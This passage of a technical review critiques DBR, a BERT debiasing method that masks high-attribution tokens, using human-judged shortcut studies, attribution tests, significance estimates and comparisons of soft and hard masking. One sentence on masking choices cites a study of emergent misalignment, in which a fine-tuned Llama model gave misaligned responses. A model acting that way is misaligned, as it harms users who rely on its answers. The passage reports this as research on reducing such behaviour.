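A stricter view would count even "excellent" as a shortcut. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses an argument by Gardner and colleagues that, in language understanding, all simple correlations between input features and labels are spurious. A review can say "far from excellent", and negation may be more common in some datasets than others, so a classifier that works only because negation is rare hasn't learned the task. But this view doesn't justify the penalty either, because it implies that the model should read "excellent" in context, while the penalty trains it to do without the word.

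### What human judges found

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) used human judges to measure how often high-scoring words are shortcuts. They trained BERT to classify reviews as positive or negative and ranked the words it relied on most. They measured reliance by attention, the weights that determine how much each token contributes to the CLS vector in the last layer. They multiplied each weight by the probability of the predicted label, averaged the results for each word over the whole dataset, and lowered the scores of rare words.

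Three crowd workers then saw each top-ranked word in several sample sentences and answered "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence". A "no" marked the word as a shortcut. The workers agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement).

On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, only one of the top 50 words was a shortcut (a precision of 0.02). The list started with "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating". On Amazon reviews of kitchen products, precision was 0.78, and the list included "utensils", "thermometer" and the brand names "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex".

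Wang and colleagues added two filters to separate shortcuts from genuine words:

- Cross-dataset comparison: They applied the same model to two datasets, rescaled the importance scores in each to run from 0 to 1, and looked for words with a high score in one and a low score in the other. They compared SST-2 with Yelp reviews, and kitchen products with electronics. "Good" matters in all of them, but "Spielberg" matters only for films.
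- Synonym replacement: The comparison also picks out genuine words that suit only one subject, such as "delicious" for restaurants. The researchers therefore replaced each remaining word with words of similar meaning and measured how much accuracy changed. Replacing a genuine word should make little difference, so they removed words whose replacement had little effect. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" flipped the prediction from negative to positive.

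The table shows the share of the top 50 words that the judges called shortcuts after each step.

| Ranking | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| With cross-dataset comparison | 0.04 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| With both filters | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

DBR performs only the step in the first row. If its scores behave like Wang and colleagues', it would mask mostly genuine words in film reviews and mostly shortcuts in kitchen reviews. DBR uses integrated gradients instead of attention, but that may not matter much. When Wang and colleagues used integrated gradients in their first step, final precision rose from 0.32 to 0.34 on SST-2 and from 0.56 to 0.60 on Yelp. A more important difference is that they ranked words over a whole dataset, while DBR picks three tokens in each sample. They also didn't test inference, fact verification or paraphrases,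 the tasks on which Li and colleagues evaluated DBR.

The judges' question also makes it easy to call a word a shortcut. A word like "utensils" doesn't determine the sentiment, but it may not predict the label in the training data or cause errors either.

The two filters would probably not help much with "not" in MNLI. If crowd workers wrote the hypotheses of a second inference dataset the same way, "not" would be important in both datasets and so would pass the comparison as genuine. A model that uses negation as a shortcut may also respond similarly to "never" and "not", so replacing one with the other would change little.

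### Why fine-tuning makes shortcuts look genuine

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, offer an explanation of why a trained model's scores don't separate shortcut words from real evidence. They selected Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative and every review containing "book" was positive, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. Before fine-tuning, the words with vectors most similar to that of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing", which means the model had come to represent the shortcut word similarly to genuinely negative words.

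A method that uses only the fine-tuned model may therefore find little difference between "movie" and "disappointing". Comparing that model with the pretrained one can reveal a difference. Chew and colleagues took a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning and measured how much the predicted sentiment of the two sets differed. "Movie", which they had tied to a label, scored 67.4, while "film", which they had not, scored 0.03.

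They also used this score to look for shortcuts in the ordinary SST-2 data. Human judges confirmed 53% of the top 50 words as shortcuts, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' method. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is approximate. The new method also doesn't need a second dataset.

One of the confirmed SST-2 shortcuts was "not". On its own, the word doesn't determine whether a review is positive, but it changes the meaning of "good" in "not good". Even a list of shortcuts checked by people can therefore contain words the classifier needs.

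### What happens when the masked words really are shortcuts

Wang and colleagues masked the shortcuts their judges had confirmed and retrained the model. This is a useful test of masking because it removes most of the doubt about which words to hide. They also tried masking the words only at test time, and in both training and testing.

Masking during training had small benefits. In six tests where the model trained on one kind of review and classified another, it changed accuracy by −0.2 to +1.4 points. The largest gain came when the model trained on kitchen reviews and classified SST-2, where accuracy rose from 71.5% to 72.8%.

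The retrained model correctly classified about 24% of the kitchen reviews that contained a shortcut and that the original model had got wrong. The researchers report this figure as 0.24, which is presumably a proportion rather than a percentage, because the original model made very few errors. But accuracy on all kitchen reviews with a shortcut stayed at 99.15%, so the retrained model must have made about as many new mistakes as it corrected.

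Another experiment used biographies of surgeons and other physicians. The training data contained few female surgeons or male physicians, which encouraged the model to use words like "she" and "his" to predict the occupation. Wang and colleagues' method worked well at finding such words: six of its top ten were on an existing list of 12 gendered words. These are the accuracies after masking, in percent:

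| Shortcuts masked in | Men | Women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.0 | 99.5 | 5.5 | 97.5 |
| Test data | 92.3 | 96.4 | 4.1 | 94.8 |
| Training data | 93.3 | 92.4 | 0.9 | 92.7 |
| Both | 94.5 | 99.1 | 4.6 | 97.3 |

Masking words only in the training data almost closed the gap between men and women, but mainly because accuracy fell by 7.1 points for women, compared with 0.8 points for men. This version is the most like DBR, which also masks words only during training but trains on the original text as well. Masking in both training and testing barely changed overall accuracy and left most of the gap. The model could evidently reach about the same accuracy using other words, some of which may also reveal a person's gender.

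### Which words DBR masks in MNLI

Li and colleagues didn't ask human judges about their masked tokens. Instead they measured how strongly the tokens are associated with each label in MNLI, using local mutual information (LMI). For a word $w$ and a label $l$,

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here $p(w,l)$ is the share of all selected tokens that are the word $w$ in a sample with label $l$. The logarithm is positive if the label is more common among samples with the word than in general. These are the words they list, with LMI in thousandths:

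| Contradiction | LMI | Entailment | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 22.7 | the | 8.88 |
| no | 22.3 | and | 2.65 |
| never | 11.7 | can | 1.25 |
| don | 3.87 | many | 0.93 |
| didn | 2.63 | good | 0.89 |
| cannot | 1.23 | great | 0.58 |

The contradiction list is good evidence that DBR finds real shortcuts. All six entries are negations or parts of them ("don" and "didn" come from "don't" and "didn't"). The values also imply that DBR selects these words often. With three equally common labels and natural logarithms, the logarithm in the formula can't exceed 1.10, so "not", "no" and "never" must make up at least 15% of the tokens selected in contradiction samples, or nearly one token for every two samples.

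The entailment list is less convincing. LMI can rank a frequent word highly even if its association with the label is weak. Suppose a word makes up 5% of the selected tokens and 45% of its occurrences are in entailment samples. Its LMI is $0.05 \times 0.45 \times \log(0.45/0.333)$, or about 6.8 thousandths. A word that makes up 0.1% of the tokens and occurs only in entailment samples has an LMI of only about 1.1 thousandths, so "the" may lead the list mostly because it is common.

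LMI also can't show whether a word is a shortcut or genuine evidence, because it measures only how often words and labels occur together. In a set of film reviews, "excellent" would have a high LMI with the positive label.

Li and colleagues noticed that some masked words carry little information, and tested a filtered variant that doesn't mask them. They took the ten words with the highest LMI for entailment and the ten for contradiction, and removed the words that appeared on both lists. With soft masking, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 68.9% on HANS and from 59.2% to 59.4% on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric. It fell from 66.4% to 66.2% on version 2 and stayed the same on MNLI, MNLI-hard and FEVER.

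The changes are too small to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that masking uninformative words hinders the model's understanding. In Modarressi and colleagues' experiments, HANS scores varied more than that between runs of the same method. On either version of FEVER-Symmetric, 0.2 points corresponds to one or two answers. The filter also leaves "not" among the masked words, so using it doesn't test whether masking necessary words does harm.

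An earlier experiment better shows how many samples contain a suspicious word. Du and colleagues also scored words by the L2 norm of their integrated gradients, and checked whether each sample's top three words were among the 5% with the highest LMI in the training data. At least one was on that list in 66% of MNLI samples, but in only 31% of FEVER samples. In the other 69% of FEVER samples, hard masking would hide three words that are not strongly associated with any label.

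These percentages measure shortcuts only indirectly. The top 5% includes function words, which are so common that any three words from a sentence might include one. Du and colleagues don't give the percentage for randomly chosen words for comparison. Their attributions also covered only the layers they had added on top of BERT.

But they found another sign that the scores reflect shortcuts. The top-scoring word was in the hypothesis in 76% to 96% of MNLI samples, depending on the label, and in the claim in 84% to 99.9% of FEVER samples. Annotators wrote the hypotheses and claims, so their habits would leave cues there. A model that carefully compared the hypothesis with the premise, or the claim with the evidence, should rely on words from both texts.

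### Can attribution find a shortcut that is known to be there?

Even if high-scoring words were usually shortcuts, DBR would still need its attribution method to identify them correctly. Different methods can rank the same word at opposite extremes. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the name "Eastwood" gets the highest score of any token from the norm of the plain gradient, the lowest from two other methods, and a middling score from integrated gradients.

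Integrated gradients with a zero baseline did poorly in their tests with planted tokens, which included three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token determined the label. In another, the token counted only if a second special token was present, and in the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

The settings used for integrated gradients made a large difference. With MASK as the baseline, the method placed between 47% and 99% of the planted tokens at the top when it used gradients of the model's score, and between 27% and 80% when it used gradients of the probability. With a zero baseline, which DBR uses, switching between score and probability made no noticeable difference, and neither did using 1,000 steps instead of 100.

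No method was best for both BERT and an older recurrent network. The norm of the plain gradient worked best for BERT, but in six of nine tests on the recurrent network it found only about half of the planted tokens.

Attribution worked better on a naturally occurring cue. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) studied film reviews that contain a rating such as "8/10". Replacing the rating with an opposing one flipped BERT's prediction in over a third of the test reviews, so the model was using it. Integrated gradients ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens in 78% of the reviews, compared with 1.7% for randomly chosen tokens.

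Whether a rating such as "8/10" is a shortcut depends on the task. The researchers count it as one because they assume the model should infer sentiment from the writing. But if the goal is only to find out whether the reviewer liked the film, the rating is excellent evidence. Attribution can show that BERT uses the rating, but not whether it should use it for a given task.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested a subtler planted cue in the language model GPT-2. They put one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones, in 0.3% of the training data. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor appeared in them. They then compared the attribution scores of the shortcut name with those of random names in the same reviews. Integrated gradients separated the two less well than LIME or a new method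 based on individual parts of the network's attention. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. Because GPT-2 reads text only from left to right, unlike BERT, the ranking may not carry over to DBR.

### Shortcuts that no single word carries

All these tests involve shortcuts that consist of particular words, but word overlap, the cue that HANS targets, is a relation between two sentences. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that even a perfect attribution method might highlight every token, which would not reveal the pattern. Bastings and colleagues left overlap out of their tests for a similar reason.

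Masking three tokens can even make the problem worse. Suppose the training data contained the pair "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", and the top tokens were "was" and "by" in the premise and the second "the" in the hypothesis. The masked pair would be:

- Premise: "The doctor ____ paid ____ the actor."
- Hypothesis: "The doctor paid ____ actor."

Masking removes the two words in the premise that show who paid whom. The remaining words are nearly the same in the premise and hypothesis, so the masked pair looks more like an entailment than the original did. The penalty would train the model to treat the masked and original pairs alike.

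Word overlap is also a necessary feature in Joshi and colleagues' sense. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but changing "actor" to "teacher" in the hypothesis makes the pair neutral. A model has to identify which words match and then check how they are arranged in each sentence.

Looking at the training data can reveal such patterns when word scores can't. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, estimated how much each training sample contributes to a given prediction. They tested this on a HANS pair, "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager", which BERT correctly labelled as entailment. One of the training samples that most supported the prediction had "Because you're having fun." as both premise and hypothesis. The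 two pairs have little in common except that each hypothesis uses only words from its premise, which suggests that BERT was using this overlap.

This approach is too slow to replace attribution in DBR. With 10,000 training samples, one prediction took about ten minutes on a single graphics processor. DBR would need to analyse every sample in the much larger MNLI training set.

DBR can still improve a model's HANS score without hiding the overlap. Du and colleagues observed that models that rely less on individual words can also do better on HANS, although HANS was designed to test a different cue. A higher HANS score is therefore not evidence that DBR masked the right tokens.

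## Does soft masking beat hard masking?

Li and colleagues compared the two versions of DBR on all three tasks. They list one group of settings, which presumably applies to both. The table shows accuracy in percent and soft masking's lead over hard masking in percentage points.

| Training data | Test set | Type | BERT | Hard masking | Soft masking | Lead of soft over hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
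| MNLI | MNLI, mismatched | ID | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 | 0.6 |
| MNLI | HANS | OOD | 62.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 | 1.2 |
| MNLI | MNLI-hard | OOD | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.8 | 0.8 |
| FEVER | FEVER development set | ID | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 1.0 |
| FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | OOD | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.2 | 4.1 |
| FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | OOD | 63.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 1.5 |
| Quora pairs | Quora development set | ID | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 0.4 |
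| Quora pairs | PAWS | OOD | 33.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 | 0.6 |

Soft masking scores higher on all eight test sets, but five of the eight leads are one point or less.

Hard masking does slightly worse than ordinary BERT on every in-distribution set. Soft masking matches BERT on MNLI, beats it on FEVER and scores 0.3 points lower on the Quora pairs. This fits Li and colleagues' reason for developing soft masking, that hiding words in every sample would damage some samples.

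On the OOD sets, the two largest gains over BERT come mostly from hard masking. It raises the HANS score by 5.0 points, and soft masking adds another 1.2. On PAWS, hard masking gains 7.7 points and soft masking another 0.6, but both methods still score below chance. Version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric is the only test where the whole improvement comes from soft masking, since hard masking scores 55.1%, the same as BERT.

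The gains over BERT are less certain than the differences between hard and soft masking. BERT's scores on FEVER (85.61%) and version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric (55.13%) match those in *Learning from others' mistakes*, so Li and colleagues may have copied them instead of retraining BERT under their own settings.

### How much of the lead could be chance?

Li and colleagues don't report how many times they trained each version or how much the scores varied between runs. If the two versions were equally good and the eight results were independent, soft masking would win all eight one time in 256. But the results come from three training sets, and a model that happens to train well on FEVER may do better on all three FEVER tests. If the scores for each task always rose and fell together, there would be only three independent results, and soft masking would win all of them one time in eight. The true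 chance is somewhere between these two figures.

Three of the test sets are also small. Each version of FEVER-Symmetric has 712 items, and the Quora part of PAWS has 677. A score of 59.2% on 712 items has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.592\times 0.408}{712}}\approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 points, so a different set of 712 similar items could easily give a score 3 points higher or lower.

Both versions answered the same items, which allows a more precise comparison. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard method. It ignores the items that both models got right or both got wrong. If $b$ is the number that only soft masking got right and $c$ the number that only hard masking got right, the test calculates

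$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If the models were equally accurate, $z$ would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. On version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric, soft masking got about 29 more items right than hard masking, so $b-c$ is about 29. Li and colleagues don't report $b$ and $c$ separately, so $z$ can't be calculated exactly. If exactly one model was right on 20% of the items (142 of them), $z$ would be 2.4, and the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. If exactly one was right on 35%, $z$ would be 1.8, which is below 1.96.

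The next table applies the same test to the other sets. The last two columns show the smallest lead that reaches the 5% threshold if exactly one of the two models is right on 10% or 20% of the items. The table leaves out MNLI-hard because Li and colleagues don't give its size.

| Test set | Items | Lead in points | Lead in answers | Threshold at 10% | Threshold at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, mismatched | 9,832 | 0.6 | 59 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
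| HANS | 30,000 | 1.2 | 360 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| FEVER development set | 16,664 | 1.0 | 167 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 712 | 4.1 | 29 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 712 | 1.5 | 11 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Quora development set | 40,430 | 0.4 | 162 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| PAWS | 677 | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The leads on PAWS and version 2 of FEVER-Symmetric do not reach the threshold, and the PAWS lead comes from about four answers. The leads on MNLI and the Quora pairs are borderline. Those on FEVER, HANS and version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric exceed both thresholds. However, the real threshold for HANS is higher, because the test assumes independent items and the HANS pairs come from just 30 templates.

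Card and colleagues also warn that when a small test finds a significant difference, it is likely to be an overestimate. The 4.1-point lead is by far the largest of the eight, and it is on one of the three smallest test sets, where chance has the most influence.

These thresholds account only for the choice of test items, but scores would also change if the same version were retrained from a different random starting point. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, scores on FEVER-Symmetric had a standard deviation of 1.5 points for ordinary BERT and 3.3 for a product-of-experts model. If each version of DBR varied by 1.5 points, single runs of two equally good versions would differ by more than 4.2 points about 5% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3.3, that threshold would be 9.1 points. The lead of 4.1 points is below both. On the FEVER development set, where the standard deviations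 were 0.3 to 0.6 points, the thresholds would be 0.8 to 1.7 points, and the lead of 1.0 falls within that range. HANS scores also vary enough between runs for chance to explain a 1.2-point lead.

Li and colleagues may have averaged several runs, since no whole number of correct answers out of 712 gives 59.2% (421 gives 59.1% and 422 gives 59.3%). An average would make the lead on version 1 more reliable. But the test set could also have had a slightly different size.

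### Other explanations for the lead

Even if soft masking is better, the comparison doesn't show why, because the two methods differ in three ways. Soft masking applies a weaker penalty on average, concentrates the penalty on samples with a high shortcut degree, and changes the masked text from one epoch to the next. Three further experiments could separate these effects.

- **Hard masking with a smaller penalty weight.** The weight would be low enough to match soft masking's average penalty, so any remaining lead would have to come from one of the other two differences.
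- **Random masking at the same rate.** Every sample would have the same probability of masking, equal to the average shortcut degree. If this worked as well as soft masking, the bias-only model would be unnecessary.
- **A fixed soft mask.** The method would make its random draws once, before training, and reuse the result in every epoch. Li and colleagues believe that new masks in each epoch make the model more robust, and this experiment would test that.

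The existing results give weak evidence about the first of these. Soft masking leads by an average of 2.2 points on the three FEVER tests, which use a penalty weight of 3, and by 0.7 points on the other five, which use a weight of 1.5. This is consistent with hard masking's penalty being too strong, especially at a weight of 3, and soft masking helping mainly by weakening it.

But the same pattern could appear if the shortcut degree works as intended. In Du and colleagues' figures, samples without a suspicious word among their top three appear to be more common in FEVER than in MNLI. Hard masking may damage these samples for no benefit, so skipping them would help more on FEVER. Running hard masking on FEVER with a weight of 1.5 would be an easy first step in distinguishing the two explanations.

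Li and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the penalty weights. If they picked the values that worked best for soft masking, hard masking was at a disadvantage.

### Do randomly chosen words work as well?

Li and colleagues didn't try hiding three random tokens instead of the three with the highest attribution, so it is unclear how much the choice of tokens contributes to either version's results.

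In other settings, the choice of what to mask matters a great deal. *TAME* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on flawed answers behaves badly more generally. A Llama model gave misaligned responses 8.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing a random 40% of the training signal reduced the rate only to 8.0%, while removing the 40% with the highest attribution reduced it to 0.4%. *MaskTune* (2022) masks parts of images. On a biased test set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 98% after masking the most influential parts and 59% after random masking.

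Results for BERT are less clear. In *MASKER*, Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) trained BERT to classify reviews of one kind as positive or negative and tested it on reviews of another kind. For each training set, they listed 20 words, either the ones that received the most attention in an ordinary BERT or random ones. They hid each occurrence of a listed word with a probability of 0.5 and trained BERT to predict the hidden words as well as classify the review. This is a form of soft masking with the same masking probability for every sample. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over five runs.

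| Training and test reviews | No masking | Random words | High-attention words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films, SST-2 films | 84.3 ± 0.2 | 87.3 ± 1.5 | 87.5 ± 1.5 |
| IMDB films, food | 87.8 ± 3.9 | 90.5 ± 1.3 | 92.0 ± 3.0 |
| SST-2 films, IMDB films | 85.3 ± 0.6 | 86.6 ± 0.9 | 87.8 ± 1.3 |
| SST-2 films, food | 84.4 ± 1.5 | 78.0 ± 0.9 | 90.1 ± 2.7 |
| Food, SST-2 films | 64.6 ± 1.3 | 78.8 ± 1.2 | 75.6 ± 4.0 |
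| Food, IMDB films | 81.3 ± 0.8 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 79.3 ± 5.1 |
| Average | 81.3 | 84.3 | 85.4 |

Masking high-attention words gains 4.1 points on average, and masking random words gains 3.0. The difference depends on one pair, SST-2 and food. On the other five pairs, masking random words gains an average of 1.1 points more.

BERT also learns by guessing hidden words during pre-training, so the extra practice may help no matter which words the method hides. Moon and colleagues got worse results when they dropped the guessing and only trained BERT to classify the masked reviews. DBR has no guessing step, so masking random words might help it less.

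Masking random words did not help in another of their experiments, which tested whether BERT was less confident about reviews from product categories it had never seen. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the model is more confident about a random familiar review than about a random unfamiliar one. AUC was 80.6% with no masking, 80.5% with random words masked and 83.3% with high-attention words masked.

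Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, tested random words with RoBERTa. Despite its name, the main part of their method leaves the text visible. At each training step it flags the quarter of the tokens with the largest attributions and penalizes the model for relying on them:

$$L_{\text{mask}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}a_i^2$$

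Here $M$ is the set of flagged tokens and $a_i$ is the attribution of token $i$. A second penalty trains the model to produce similar representations for the original text and a copy in which other words replace the flagged ones.

The researchers used reviews of films, Amazon products and hotels, along with posts from Twitter. They trained on three of the four kinds of text and tested on the fourth. For each run they calculated the difference between the F1 scores on the familiar and the unfamiliar text. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true positives it finds, and it runs from 0 to 1. These are the averages and standard deviations over eight runs:

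| Unfamiliar text | Tokens flagged by attribution | Tokens flagged at random |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.244 ± 0.015 | 0.261 ± 0.020 |
| Film reviews | 0.017 ± 0.006 | 0.016 ± 0.005 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.021 ± 0.007 | 0.018 ± 0.004 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.031 ± 0.009 | 0.033 ± 0.009 |

Choosing tokens by attribution narrows the gap by 0.017 on tweets, the hardest case, but the spreads overlap. With eight runs each, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is roughly −0.002 to 0.036. The method brings no clear gain on the three kinds of review.

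The Amazon figures are also hard to interpret, because the full method scored higher on the unfamiliar reviews (0.935) than on the familiar text (0.914). The researchers report the gap as an absolute difference, so a smaller gap on Amazon could mean a lower score on the unfamiliar reviews.

Harkare and colleagues found weak evidence that attribution picks more useful words than chance does. They didn't test a version that only hides the flagged words, so their experiment doesn't compare hard masking with a softer method.

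### Masking words or penalizing their influence

*Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (Bose, Aletras and colleagues, 2022) compared masking with a softer treatment, using BERT. A hate speech classifier trained on one collection of posts often learns cues that fail on another. For example, one classifier labelled "Genocide is never ok" as hateful.

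After each epoch, their method looks at the classifier's mistakes on about 1,000 labelled posts from the collection it will be tested on. It flags words that strongly influence false alarms but not correct detections of hate, provided they are also among the 500 words most associated with hate in the training data. It flags words behind missed hate speech in a similar way. In the next epoch it does one of two things with the flagged words. The first option is to mask them in the training posts. The other is to leave the text intact and add a penalty on their attributions:

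$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_{t}\phi(t)^2$$

where $\phi(t)$ is the attribution of flagged word $t$. Bose and colleagues introduced the penalty because they thought masking might remove too much information.

They used three collections, which gave six pairs of training and test data, and ran every experiment five times. The table shows macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes) as a percentage, averaged over the six pairs. Ordinary BERT scored 57.3.

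| Attribution method | Masking the words | Penalizing their attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weighted by gradients | 57.8 | 58.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 58.2 | 58.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 57.8 | 58.4 |

The penalty averages 0.6 to 0.9 points higher than masking with each of the three attribution methods. It scores higher in 12 of the 18 individual comparisons, but in only two of the six with DeepLIFT. Standard deviations range from 0.6 to 5.5 points, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance. Bose and colleagues tested both options against ordinary BERT and found significant improvements in 10 of 18 cases for the penalty and 6 of 18 for masking, but they didn't test the two options against each other.

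Bose and colleagues' penalty is soft in a different way from DBR's soft masking. It applies to every flagged word and hides none of them, so the result doesn't show whether shortcut degrees are useful. Their masking is also harsher than DBR's hard masking, because the classifier trains only on the masked posts, while DBR always keeps the original text in the cross-entropy loss.

Their method also needs labelled posts from the test collection, both to find the words and to choose the best model, whereas DBR selects tokens using only the training data. Those posts make it much easier to identify cues that will fail, so the words in their experiment were probably better targets than DBR's top three.

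A softer treatment doesn't necessarily protect in-distribution accuracy either. On the collections used for training, macro-F1 averaged 71.3 for ordinary BERT and between 68.2 and 69.4 with the penalty. Part of this drop may be because the researchers chose the penalized models by their performance on the other collection. They don't report the corresponding figures for masking.

### Masks on weights instead of words

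Some debiasing methods apply hard or soft masks to the weights inside a network. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) learn a score for each weight in a fine-tuned BERT, using a loss that down-weights shortcut samples, and switch off the weights with low scores. With bias-only models that didn't require knowing the shortcut, accuracy on HANS rose from 62.0% to between 67.9% and 68.7%, averaged over five runs. Removing weights with an ordinary loss gave 64.2%. Every weight is either on or off, and the researchers didn't test a soft version.

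*SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares soft and hard weight masks in models that classify medical images. The soft mask multiplies each weight's updates by a number from 0 to 1, which is higher if the weight contributes more to bias than to accurate predictions. The hard mask updates only the weights whose number is above a threshold. In a test on skin images, where the aim was to reduce skin-tone bias, AUC was 0.668 with the soft mask, 0.622 with the hard mask and 0.615 with random mask values. When the aim was to reduce gender bias, the three scores were almost the same, at 0.789, 0.788 and 0.787.

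The skin-tone result doesn't carry over to words because the two kinds of mask work differently. A weight can receive 30% of its usual update, but a word in DBR is either visible or hidden each time the model processes the text. A weight mask also affects how the model handles every image, while a word mask changes one sample. Softening the mask has opposite effects in the two methods. Yan and colleagues' soft mask lets training change weights that the hard mask would freeze, whereas DBR's soft mask leaves unchanged many samples that hard masking would alter.

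## How far can the ID and OOD comparisons be trusted?

In most debiasing papers, researchers train a model on one dataset, such as MNLI, and report both its ID and OOD scores. They consider a method best if it raises the OOD score most while lowering the ID score least. Li and colleagues use this standard to compare DBR with eight earlier methods.

### The trade-off between the two scores

A model that stops using a shortcut will lose some ID accuracy unless it learns to classify the same samples from genuine evidence. A small drop in ID accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a method has damaged the model, and accuracy may stay the same because the model still uses the shortcut.

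In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues compared three methods that used the same bias-only model on each task. They trained each method five times. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with standard deviations.

| Training method | HANS | FEVER development set | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 64.4 ± 0.6 |
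| Product of experts | 69.2 ± 2.6 | 83.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.5 | 65.5 ± 0.7 |
| Learned-mixin | 64.9 ± 2.4 | 83.1 ± 0.7 | 60.4 ± 2.4 | 64.9 ± 1.6 |
| Confidence regularization | 69.1 ± 1.2 | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.4 | 66.2 ± 0.6 |

Product of experts and confidence regularization score about the same on HANS. Their averages differ by 0.1 points, well below the standard error of the product of experts average, which is $2.6/\sqrt5$, or 1.2 points, over five runs. Product of experts lowered ID accuracy on both MNLI and FEVER, by 2.5 points on FEVER, while confidence regularization did not lower it on either.

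The choice is less clear on MNLI-hard, for which the researchers used a hypothesis-only model to find shortcut samples. Product of experts raised accuracy on the matched hard set from 76.8% to 79.8% but lowered it by 0.8 points on the ordinary development set. Confidence regularization reached only 78.3% on the hard set but did not reduce accuracy on the development set. Which method is better depends on how often the model will be used on text where the shortcut fails.

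Learned-mixin did worst overall, scoring 79.2% on the hard set and losing 3.8 points on the development set. It may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had no suitable data for tuning its entropy penalty and used the default strength.

### Where the rows in DBR's table come from

Li and colleagues took their figures for reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization from an earlier paper, and most of their other rows also match published results. One of the methods they compare against is debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), from *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* by Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022). DCT adds a loss that pulls together BERT's internal vectors for samples with the same label but different shortcuts, and pushes apart the vectors for samples with similar shortcuts but different labels.

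The next table lists the sources for seven of the eight competing methods. The last two columns compare each HANS score with ordinary BERT's score in the same source.

| Method | Source | Bias-only model | MNLI | HANS | Ordinary BERT on HANS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Utama and colleagues | BERT trained on 2,000 samples | 81.4 | 68.6 | 61.5 | 7.1 |
| Product of experts | Utama and colleagues | BERT trained on 2,000 samples | 80.7 | 68.5 | 61.5 | 7.0 |
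| Confidence regularization | Utama and colleagues | BERT trained on 2,000 samples | 83.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 | 6.2 |
| Learned-mixin | Clark and colleagues | Word-overlap classifier | 84.3 | 64.0 | 62.4 | 1.6 |
| Soft label encoding | He and colleagues | None | 81.2 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 5.7 |
| Debiasing Masks | Meissner and colleagues | BERT trained on 2,000 samples | 81.8 | 68.7 | 62.0 | 6.7 |
| DCT | Lyu and colleagues | TinyBERT | 84.2 | 68.3 | 61.2 | 7.1 |
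| DBR, soft masking | Li and colleagues | Small network that sees three tokens | 84.5 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 6.2 |

Li and colleagues write that DBR outperforms all the other methods on HANS and MNLI-hard, but in their own HANS results Debiasing Masks scores 68.7%, and reweighting scores 68.6%, the same as soft masking. Seven of the eight methods above are within one point of each other, and Li and colleagues give no spreads, so the order means little. In gain over ordinary BERT, soft masking is level with confidence regularization and behind four other methods.

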